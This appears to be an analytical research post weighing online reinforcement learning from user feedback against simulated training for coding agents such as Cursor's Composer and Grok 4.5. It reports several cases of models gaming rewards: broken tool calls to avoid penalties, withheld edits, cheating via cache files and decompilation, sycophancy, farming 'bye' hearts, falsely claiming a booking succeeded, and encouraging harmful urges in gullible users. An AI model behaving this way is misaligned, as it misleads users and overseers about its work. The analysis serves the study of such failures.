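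An agent can also raise the first figure in the table by making fewer risky edits, without writing better code. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 80 are easy and users keep 70% of the edits, while 20 are risky and users keep 20%. Overall, 60 edits out of 100 persist. If the agent stops editing on three of the risky requests, 59.4 edits out of 97 persist, or 61.2%. That is a relative gain of 2%, close to the reported one. Tab's acceptance rate rose mostly because it withheld suggestions that were likely to be rejected, which helps a programmer who doesn't want to be interrupted but not one who has asked an agent for an edit. Cursor did not report how often the two versions of Composer made an edit, and that rate fell sharply at one point in training.

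### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. One was the fall in editing, and the other involved tool calls. Composer sometimes produced calls in a format the harness could not execute, and Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

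It is ordinary practice to discard examples that fail for reasons outside the model's control. *Li²SAO* (2026), which trains coding agents on prepared tasks, excludes rollouts that fail because the system cannot create the test environment or reach the model. Invalid tool calls differ from these failures because a model can easily produce them.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure −1, and Composer fails 80% of the time on some kind of task. An honest attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken call counts as zero because its example is discarded. The discarded example produces no update, but each failed attempt makes honest attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including the broken call. Nothing in the data then makes the broken call less likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative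 examples.

Needless questions are a harder case because asking is often right. In the `mean` example, one question would settle whether the programmer wants a zero or an error message. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Tab also earns zero for silence, but its reward favors a suggestion once acceptance is likely enough. Composer's reward never shifted the incentive back toward editing, because of a flaw that Jackson and colleagues do not specify, and the share of responses with edits dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits.

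The rate of editing can be stable and still be wrong. To set the incentive correctly, Cursor would have to know how much a clarifying question helps the user, which depends on how ambiguous the request was and how much work a wrong edit would create. The published account does not describe how the new reward handles this.

### Whether users catch a model that cheats

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in online RL than in simulated RL, but also harder to sustain. A model that cheats on a prepared test gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but reward hacking occurs exactly when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

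Their own two cases give the argument limited support. Users presumably disliked broken tool calls, but their dislike could not affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. In the other case, the engineers found the problem by monitoring the rate of editing. Monitoring also works in simulated RL. While training Composer 2.5 on prepared tasks, Cursor used monitoring agents to catch the model cheating, without any user complaints. The model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and had decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

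Users' feedback is even less helpful when they like the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

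OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Its automatic tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update on 24 and 25 April. It had recognized the problem by 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

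OpenAI changed several things at once, so this case does not isolate the effect of user feedback. It is still direct evidence against relying on users to expose a bad reward, because the company overruled testers who had noticed something wrong on the grounds that users approved. The speed of the correction partly supports Cursor, since a problem missed in a small test was found within days of wide release. However, a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours could release more than 20 between the start of such an update and the end of its rollback, each trained on responses to the previous one.

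In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues found the same effect while controlling the strength of the incentive. They first trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then trained three copies of a chatbot, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same.

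| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Meta's chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer drifted toward asking questions. Both changes resulted from accidents in how the reward was collected. In the A/B test, users gave the most hearts to the version with the most obvious reward hacking.

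A user may also reward a failure that they cannot see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one scenario, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip.

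In another scenario, simulated users asked a chatbot for advice about harmful urges. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges, and the background descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which suggests that regression tests like Cursor's could also miss such behavior. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

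The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would do so. It does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users whose ratings are easy to manipulate. Programmers can check a response by running the code, unlike people seeking comfort, but an agent could still mislead them. For example, it could stop `mean` from crashing by adding code that hides the error. If the programmer sees that the crash has gone, keeps the edit and asks for the next feature, both of Cursor's measures record a success.

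Cursor's claim therefore holds for cheating that leaves a task obviously unfinished, but not for changes that users enjoy or faults that appear only after the company has collected the reward. Persistence of code is a better safeguard than a heart or a thumbs-up because keeping bad code harms the user. How much better depends on how long Cursor waits before measuring it, and a five-hour cycle doesn't allow a long wait.

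### Learning from the correction itself

A reward reduces a user's response to one number. If the user writes "raise an error, don't return 0", a reward of −1 discards most of that message. Several research groups have looked for ways to use the discarded information.

The most direct method is to train the model on the user's own final version of the code. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* for code completion in CodeBuddy, the coding assistant of the Chinese technology company Tencent. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, their system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished working between those two pieces of code, the system extracts whatever is there. A language model trims this to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and a further check removes unsafe or inconsistent examples. The team then fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion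 weights to produce the trimmed code. For every ten examples with code, the training data included about one in which the right answer was to suggest nothing.

Over five months, as the team improved this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 25.0% of suggestions from the model without this training and 37.6% from the model with it. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside. As with Tab, much of the improvement seems to come from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

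The main training set had only 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2% of the roughly 2.7 million requests that CodeBuddy's 10,000 daily users make each day. Tab receives at least 25 million requests between updates. A smaller set is to be expected, because a finished piece of code shows the model what to write, while a rejection shows only that something was wrong. The examples also don't have to be on-policy. But a model trained this way copies whatever code users settle for, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge may be a quick workaround.

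Agents rarely leave such a tidy gap to fill. An alternative is to ask how the model would have acted if it had seen the user's reply in advance. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) puts the reply into the model's input and recalculates the probability of each token in the original response. For a request x, a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and a reply o, the signal for token i is

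Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model originally gave `return 0` a probability of 60%, but only 3% once the input includes the programmer's objection. The signal is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0, so training strongly discourages that line. The steps that located the function have almost the same probability as before, so their signal is near zero. This gives each token its own credit, provided the model can tell what the complaint refers to. If the user is wrong, the model will learn the user's mistake.

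Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a closely related method. At a step where the model went wrong, the training system inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. It then shifts the model's probabilities at that step without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint. The hint doesn't come from a user, but the method addresses the same problem of correcting one error in a very long rollout. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies the idea more broadly, to whatever follows an agent's action, including user replies and command output. From these it separately extracts how good the action was and how it should have been different.

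Users may also reveal more by using the software than by commenting on it. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, asked 24 people to do tasks on 200 websites that coding agents had built. The participants produced 355 usable screen recordings and 341 written critiques. A language model analyzed the recordings and found 585 problems, including moments when a participant seemed confused. Another agent revised the websites to fix them. The researchers then traced each changed line to the step in the original rollout that had last written it and corrected that step, producing a complete improved rollout for fine-tuning.

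One study trained separate versions of two models on critiques from four sources: recordings, written comments, an agent that used the websites, and an agent that read the code. For both models, people comparing the resulting websites rated the version trained on recordings highest. The study is small and covers only websites, where confusion is visible on screen. A recording would show much less about a fault in a data-processing script.

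Some corrections don't require training. An update to the weights affects all users of the model, but many corrections express one person's preference, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow preferences that users have already expressed, using 29 checks based on real coding sessions. Six models complied 31.6% of the time without a reminder and 42.5% with a memory system that retrieved old corrections. Compliance reached 70.1% when the researchers turned the corrections into explicit rules and checked the agent's work against them. Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organizations through online RL. For explicit preferences, stored rules may provide part of the same benefit with fewer resources, and the user can read and change the rules.

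### Longer tasks

When Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work longer in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

The verdicts on longer tasks have to be clear enough to make up for there being far fewer of them. If one eight-hour task replaces sixteen half-hour tasks, the company receives one final verdict instead of sixteen. The number of sessions needed to detect a difference of size d is proportional to 1/d², so with a sixteenth of the data, a change must have four times as large an effect on the outcome to be detectable. Whether a finished feature works may well provide a signal that strong. But each verdict also covers far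 more steps, which makes credit assignment harder. Dong and colleagues expect this to be a significant problem for work that lasts days or weeks, because many different proposals may have contributed to the final code.

Long tasks also conflict with frequent releases. An eight-hour task outlasts a five-hour cycle, so Cursor may have replaced the checkpoint that did the work by the time the user responds. The probability ratios that correct for slightly old data work less well on long rollouts, because they multiply across every step. If each of 200 steps has become 1% more likely, the rollout has become 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, times as likely. A correction that large makes the update depend heavily on a few rollouts, and capping it brings back some of the bias from using old data. Cursor would have to release new versions less often or rely more on signals that arrive while the agent is still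 working.

Users still send such signals. In June 2026, about a third of one-message conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of those with 12 or more turns. Of these pull requests, 67% merged after one-message conversations and 59% after the longer ones. Each extra message can correct the agent before the work is accepted or rejected, although people may just persist longer with tasks that are going well.

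Users who assign the most work to agents may give each one less attention. In the most engaged group of Cursor's users, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. Someone supervising several agents at once has less time to check each one's work, so an edit that stays in their codebase may be one they never read.

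## How much use adds to training in simulated environments

Online RL made Composer's edits slightly more likely to remain in users' code. The argument's second premise is that use adds something simulated training does not supply. This is harder to test because information from users reaches a model in several ways, including through the simulated exercises.

### Four routes from use to a better model

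| Route | What it can teach | Time until users get the result |
|---|---|---|
| Online RL | Which of the current model's actions users keep, undo or complain about | Hours |
| Session logs as training text | How developers work, what private codebases look like, how people correct an agent | Weeks to months |
| Failures turned into tasks and tests | How to do work that current models get wrong | Weeks to months |
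| A/B tests between checkpoints | Which finished model suits users best | Days to weeks |

Suppose again that an agent makes `mean` return 0 for an empty list when the programmer wanted an error message. Online RL can use the programmer's response within hours, but the reward doesn't include the programmer's reasons for it.

Session logs include the reasons users give for their corrections. A model trained on the transcripts as text learns to predict all of it, including a message such as "raise an error, don't return 0" and the edit that followed. It also learns to reproduce the agent's original mistake, unless the company filters that mistake out. If the logs include sessions with other companies' models, which Cursor also offers, part of the gain comes from imitating those models and not from users.

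Companies usually can't use logs until they train the next model. Elon Musk said that Grok 4.5 received Cursor's data in "supplemental training", a stage after the main pretraining, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The main pretraining had finished by late May and the model came out on 8 July, so even the results of this late stage took about six weeks to reach customers.

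An engineer can also turn the failed session into an exercise with a copy of the codebase, the same vague request and a test that checks for an error, perhaps because all the neighboring functions raise one. A model can then attempt the exercise thousands of times, and later models can train on it too. The hard part is working out what the right answer was and writing a test that every good solution passes.

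A/B tests help a company choose between checkpoints but don't change any weights, so the gain depends on how much the candidates differ. If the candidates' true rates of code retention have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 points above their mean, and the best of 30 only about 2 points. Measurement error reduces the gain further. Choosing can also achieve little when all the candidates are weak. GitHub went through nearly thirty completion models, and none was good enough to release.

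### Training Composer 2 in a copy of the product

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the model's gains to continued pretraining and RL in simulated environments. It does not describe online RL, although Cursor described its five-hour cycle at about the same time.

The team first compared three openly available models as possible starting points. For one test, FreshBench, it looked for moments when an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned the missing knowledge into questions. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of them, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on two other tests, but Kimi K2.5 was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

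Continued pretraining used sequences of 32,000 tokens and then, for a shorter period, 256,000 tokens, so that the model could follow long sessions. The model's prediction error on Cursor's private code fell log-linearly, so each equal improvement required multiplying the data by the same factor. If session logs follow the same pattern, going from 2 trillion tokens to 4 trillion would help only as much as going from 1 trillion to 2 trillion.

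Cursor ran a second copy of its servers for reinforcement learning, so the agent had nearly the same tools in training as in the product. Each rollout ran in its own virtual machine, with a browser and a full development environment. One cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 per second.

In such a copy, the agent can attempt the same request many times, which a live user would never allow. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Across all requests, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Among attempts at a single request, it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Comparing attempts at the same request therefore removes the 64% of the variance that comes from differences in difficulty. Online RL gets one attempt per request, so developers can only estimate the effect of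 difficulty and subtract it from the reward.

Simulated training seems to have extended the range of problems that Composer 2 could solve. During training, both its average score and its chance of solving a problem in at least one of several attempts rose. If reinforcement learning only made a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, as some researchers suspect, only the average score would have risen.

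Simulated training can even include some of users' tastes, provided that engineers can write them down. Composer's reward subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

The quantity x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2 when x is 3 and 4 when x is 8, so the first 3 units of effort add as much penalty as the next 5. The curve flattens because people mind a delay more on an easy request than on a long task. The right values of k and q depend on how patient users are, which no automatic test can determine.

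### Tests drawn from real sessions

Cursor built CursorBench because public tests of coding agents only loosely predicted how useful its models were. SWE-bench, the best-known family of such tests, consists mainly of isolated bug fixes in open-source projects. Its task descriptions are long and precise, whereas real requests often have several good solutions. The benchmark's solutions have also been public for years, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one version after finding that leading models could reproduce fixes from memory. Most public tests check only whether the code works, but programmers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent interacts with them.

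CursorBench's short task descriptions require large changes. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, the programmer says that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with production logs full of irrelevant warnings. The cause is a bug in a tool that translates the code for older systems, which makes the program store the first attempt's error and raise it again later.

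Cursor also has separate tests for behavior that users notice. They check how the model handles ambiguous requests, whether it leaves the code alone when someone has only asked a question, and how it responds to interruptions.

Composer 2's improvement over its base model depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
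| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

These scores come from Cursor's own harness. Compared with the scores Kimi K2.5's developer reported, the gain falls to 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench may show a larger gain because it resembles real work more closely. But Composer 2, unlike Kimi K2.5, was trained in Cursor's harness on tasks chosen to match common uses of the product.

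Cursor's simulation already contained a good deal of knowledge gained from use of its product. A company without users could have rented the same computers, but it would have had to guess which tasks to prepare. However, this knowledge may come from a small amount of use. CursorBench relies on sessions by Cursor's own engineering team, not its customers, so it reflects the habits of one company's programmers.

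### More simulation at companies with many users

Cursor relied mainly on more simulation for its next model, Composer 2.5. Cursor reported that the model started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a codebase with many tests while keeping the rest working. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests score the result, so the method needs real codebases but no feedback from users.

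Cursor needed harder tasks because Composer had begun to solve most of the existing ones. If the model passes a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that some attempts pass and others fail is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures. If the model's chance of solving the task is 95%, only 34% of groups include both. In the remaining 66%, all attempts do equally well, so comparing them teaches the model nothing about correctness. Customers' requests pose the same problem if the model already handles most of them, but they have the advantage that people bring harder work as the agents improve.

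Composer 2.5 also received the targeted text feedback described earlier, in which a hint at one point in a rollout shows the model how to act differently. Cursor applied it to coding style and communication, which existing tests measure poorly. An engineer who knows that users dislike a certain kind of explanation can correct it directly, without waiting for enough dissatisfied replies to affect an average, though the engineer may have learned of the problem from users.

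Cognition made a similar choice for its coding agent. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, SWE-1.5, but with about a hundred times as much computation available for reinforcement learning. The preview version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. If the extra computation explained the whole gain and each doubling contributed equally, a doubling would have raised the score by about 1.6%. Cognition also improved its training method and exercises, so the true figure is probably lower.

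The additional training made SWE-1.6 worse in ways that did not show up in the benchmark. The model tended to overthink and to check its work repeatedly. It also learned to search files with complex terminal commands instead of the tools provided, because the commands were more powerful. Users had to approve these commands every 10 to 20 seconds and found it harder to follow what the agent was doing. Composer 2 had developed a similar habit in training, sometimes using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to discourage such behavior.

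Cognition noticed the overthinking when its own staff used the model. It then gave a small group of customers early access and planned to use their feedback to tune the model's behavior. It had also asked Windsurf users to compare models blind on real tasks. SWE-1.5 did better than the company expected, which Baronio and colleagues attribute largely to its speed. This is good evidence that use exposes faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for the value of millions of sessions, because a few dozen people are enough to notice that an agent asks for approval too often.

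### Grok 4.5 and trillions of tokens of Cursor data

The largest known use of session logs came in July 2026 with Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its training included trillions of tokens of data on how users and agents interact with codebases and software tools. In independent tests, the model scored 54 on a general index of AI ability, 16 points above Grok 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026), and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

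It is tempting to credit Cursor's data with the 16 points, but a great deal else changed. The new model had 1.5 trillion weights, three times as many as its predecessor. A larger model generally requires more computation to train. Compared with Composer 2.5, the data included more research papers, science problems and office work. Developers also prepared new reinforcement learning tasks that even leading models failed, with agents building many of the environments. The total gain can be written as

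16 = size + computation + other data + RL tasks + usage data + interactions

That is one equation with six unknowns. The interactions matter because a larger model may, for example, learn more from the same logs.

Some of the improvement probably did not come from coding sessions. The model went from answering 35% of factual questions correctly to 52%, and Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly know more. Other developers also advanced quickly, presumably without Cursor's logs, although they have users of their own. Within about a week of Grok 4.5's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

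Results on coding were mixed too. In *Model Drop*, handyai reported that Grok 4.5 scored 53% on DeepSWE, a test that runs every model in the same neutral harness, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 70%. If trillions of tokens of real sessions gave a decisive advantage, it should have appeared in a test of software engineering.

CursorBench scores cannot settle the question, because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase. Cursor had built the benchmark from private code to avoid this kind of contamination. Many of the tasks come from work on Cursor's codebase, so the training data may have contained the code the model had to repair, and possibly some of the repairs. Cursor left the scores out of the announcement, said the size of the effect was unclear and removed the snapshot from the data for later models.

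Grok 4.6, released in August, scored 61 on the general index, 5 points more than Grok 4.5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This implies that Grok 4.5 scored 56, but its score published in July was 54, so the score of an unchanged model moved by 2 points in a month. Small differences on the index are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists five changes: a longer supplemental training run, model-generated data, engineering data, an improved training method and a wider range of reinforcement learning tasks. Grok 4.5 also produced new example rollouts for fine-tuning, and automatic checks filtered them. Cursor did not name new user sessions as a cause of the gain, though the engineering data could include some. The gain is at least consistent with rapid progress from model-generated data and simulated tasks.

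SpaceX released Grok 4.7, the newest model in the series, on 21 September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company credits the model's performance to a new base model, and that the model also trained for longer on harder tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents it as a model for long-running work. On CursorBench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark, it scored 46.3%, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6 but below the 51.8% of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Cursor ran Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6, so part of the improvement may come from extra thinking time rather than training.

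Anthropic's lead on Cursor's own benchmark suggests that Cursor's logs aren't indispensable. It doesn't show that training on data from use is unimportant, since Anthropic has a popular coding agent and could learn from its own users.

### Gains in different units

The published gains come from such different measurements that nobody can rank them directly.

| Comparison | What changed | Reported gain |
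|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 before and after online RL | Training on users' responses | 2.28% more edits persist |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and simulated RL | 25.3 points on CursorBench |
| SWE-1.5 to SWE-1.6 preview | Much more simulated RL, better exercises | 11% on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 | Size, data, RL tasks and Cursor's logs | 16 points on a general index |
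| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | Longer training, model-generated data, RL tasks | 5 points on a general index |

The 2.28% gain from online RL is much smaller than the 25-point gain from Composer 2's training, but the two are not directly comparable. The first measures whether edits persisted in real codebases, where many outcomes have nothing to do with the model. Programmers delete even good code when their plans change, so a much better agent might raise persistence by only a few percent. The starting points also differed, since online RL began with a finished product and Composer 2's training began with a general model that had never worked in Cursor's harness.

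Cursor could estimate how many benchmark points a gain in edit persistence is worth by running an A/B test between two models with known benchmark scores. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3, a difference of 17.1 points. If Composer 2's edits persisted 10% more often than Composer 1.5's, and the relationship were linear, the 2.28% gain from online RL would be worth about 3.9 points. If Composer 2 raised persistence by only 4%, the gain from online RL would be worth almost 10 points, which would make online RL a major source of improvement. Cursor has not published such a comparison.

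Cost would matter even if the units matched. The five-hour cycle uses sessions that customers are running anyway, whereas the company has to pay for every rollout in simulated RL. But simulated training can use as many attempts as the company can afford, and failed experiments don't disrupt customers' work. A fair comparison would measure the gain from each method for the same amount of computation and engineering time.

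### The case for users and the case for tests

The main advantage of real users over simulated environments is that they know what they want. If a request to fix `mean` doesn't say what the user wants, more computation can't recover it from the request alone. Use can show which choice people make in each kind of codebase, and whether they would have preferred the assistant to ask. It also reveals tasks that nobody at the company thought of. Cursor, for example, updated CursorBench when it saw developers handing experiment monitoring and data analysis to agents.

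This advantage is greatest where quality depends on taste or circumstance, and smaller where the result is easy to check. For example, a programmer's approval adds little to a thorough test of a sorting function. For work of this kind, tests are inexpensive to run and provide a consistent reward, and the company can set harder tasks than any customer asks for. Tests can also catch errors that a satisfied user never notices.

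A model can hack rewards based on tests or on users' impressions, but a company can inspect and fix a flawed test more easily than a user's mistaken impression.

On the available evidence, simulated RL appears to produce most of the increase in what agents can do, while use helps developers decide which tasks to simulate and which habits to correct. This supports a weak form of the second premise, because use supplies information that simulation lacks. A stronger form, in which models keep improving in proportion to the number of users, has little support so far. If closely studying a modest number of sessions provides most of the benefit of use, an AI laboratory could get much of that benefit from its own staff.

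### Two runs that differ only in usage data

A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of usage data. SpaceXAI probably already has the main thing this experiment requires, a checkpoint of Grok 4.5 from before it was trained on Cursor's data. Such a checkpoint should exist if the data entered only in supplemental training, as Musk's description suggests.

Developers could make two copies of that checkpoint and train one on Cursor's session logs. The other would train on the same number of tokens from public code, technical discussions and sessions that agents generate by themselves. Both would then go through fine-tuning and simulated RL with the same tasks and the same amount of computation. The amount of text must match because a model that trained for longer would probably improve anyway.

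A second pair of runs could test online RL. One copy of a finished agent would train on users' responses, while the other would spend the same computation on additional exercises. Combining both experiments gives four versions:

| | More simulated RL | Online RL |
|---|---|---|
| Other text | Neither kind of usage data | Users' responses only |
| Session logs | Logs only | Both |

This design also shows whether the two kinds of data overlap. If logs alone add 3 points, online RL alone adds 2, and the two together add only 3, then the model has already learned from the logs what it would learn from users' responses.

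The tests would have to come from codebases absent from the logs, or the accident with Cursor's code could happen again. They should include clear tasks with automatic scoring, vague requests that programmers judge without knowing which model did the work, and tasks from AI research. A benefit limited to vague requests would support the view that users supply taste and intent, but only a benefit on the research tasks would support the larger argument.

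Scores also vary by chance, so two training runs on identical data can end with different results. If the standard deviation between such runs is 1 point, reliably detecting a 2-point benefit takes roughly 16 × 1² / 2², or 4, runs of each version. All four versions would need 16 runs, which is hardly practical for a model with 1.5 trillion weights.

Using smaller models would make the experiment affordable. Cursor has already compared three copies of a 30-billion-weight model that differed only in the amount of continued pretraining. It could run a similar comparison by training one copy without session logs, one on a tenth of the available logs and one on all of them. If the model trained on a tenth did nearly as well as the one trained on all of them, having ten times as many users would be worth little. Logs might help a small model more than a large one, so developers would have to repeat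 the comparison at two or three sizes to see whether the benefit shrinks as models grow.

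## Whose coding sessions may be used for training

A company may be able to train its coding assistant on only some users' sessions, even if it has millions of users. To train on a session, the company has to store the code the model was given, what the model did and how the user responded. Many users don't allow this. Cursor said that 50% of its users had privacy mode enabled, according to a May 2025 post by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI.

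Half the users may account for much more or much less than half the data, because the most engaged 10% consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If 50% of all users had privacy mode on, including 80% of the most engaged group, Cursor could train on only about 31% of tokens. If the overall share were still 50% but only 20% of the most engaged group had it on, Cursor could train on 69%.

Even if only a third of Tab's 400 million daily requests could be used, that would leave more than 130 million a day. The larger problem is that the remaining sessions come from different people, doing different work, than the excluded ones.

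### Individual and business accounts

Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets, and train its models on them, if Privacy Mode is off. If Privacy Mode is on, Cursor does not train on customers' data, and its agreements with other model providers prohibit them from doing so. Individual users choose the setting. For teams, it is on by default, and Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

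SpaceX's purchase of Cursor did not change this rule. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in the version dated 3 September 2026, three weeks after the sale. But the permission to "train our models" may now cover more, since Cursor belongs to a company that also trains Grok. Penn (2026), a commentator and not a lawyer, argued in *Warning* before the sale that the business-transfer clauses in both companies' privacy policies would let SpaceX's AI arm take over Cursor's existing user data without asking for consent again.

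Other coding assistants also treat individuals and businesses differently. The table compares Cursor with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Zed, an editor that also offers several companies' models. The Claude Code entry is based on Anthropic's *Data usage*, and the GitHub Copilot entry on *xAI 旗下 Grok CLI 被曝默认静默上传用户完整代码仓库，引发隐私争议* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
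|---|---|---|
| Cursor | May train if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode on by default |
| Claude Code | Trains if the user's setting allows it | No training of generative models |
| GitHub Copilot | Users of the free version can switch training off | Enterprise version can keep data inside the company |
| Zed | Trains only if the user opts in | Sharing off by default, and members cannot opt in |

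Zed gets data only from individuals who opt in, while GitHub gets it from everyone on Copilot's free version who doesn't opt out, including people who never look at the setting. At businesses, the decision is usually made by an administrator, who has little reason to share an employer's code. Zed's *Privacy for Business* describes removing the choice from individual members.

The missing sessions can change what a model learns. Suppose an agent makes `mean` return 0 for an empty list. Individuals keep that edit 70% of the time, while company programmers, who worry about false zeros in reports, keep it 20% of the time. If companies account for 70% of all sessions, users keep the edit 35% of the time overall. If companies account for only 20% of the sessions available for training, the edit is kept in 60% of the training data. Training would then favor an edit that most users undo, unless the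 model can distinguish the two kinds of programmer from the surrounding code.

Developers could give more weight to the company sessions they have. This works only if those sessions resemble the missing ones, but firms that permit training probably have less sensitive code than firms that forbid it.

### Storing code without training on it

A company may keep a session for reasons other than training. Anthropic says it requires 30-day data retention for safety monitoring on some of its models, including Claude Fable 5.1, unless it has expressly exempted the customer. Cursor keeps such models off until an administrator approves them. According to a thread on Cursor's user forum, *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*, the requirement covers only requests sent to Fable and still applies when customers connect through their own Anthropic account.

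Willison describes a much shorter limit for Cursor's own servers. In privacy mode, the company avoids storing raw code for longer than a single request takes, though it does keep embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of code and let the agent search by meaning. So short a limit rules out training on transcripts, and it also prevents Cursor from going back to a session a week later and turning it into a training exercise.

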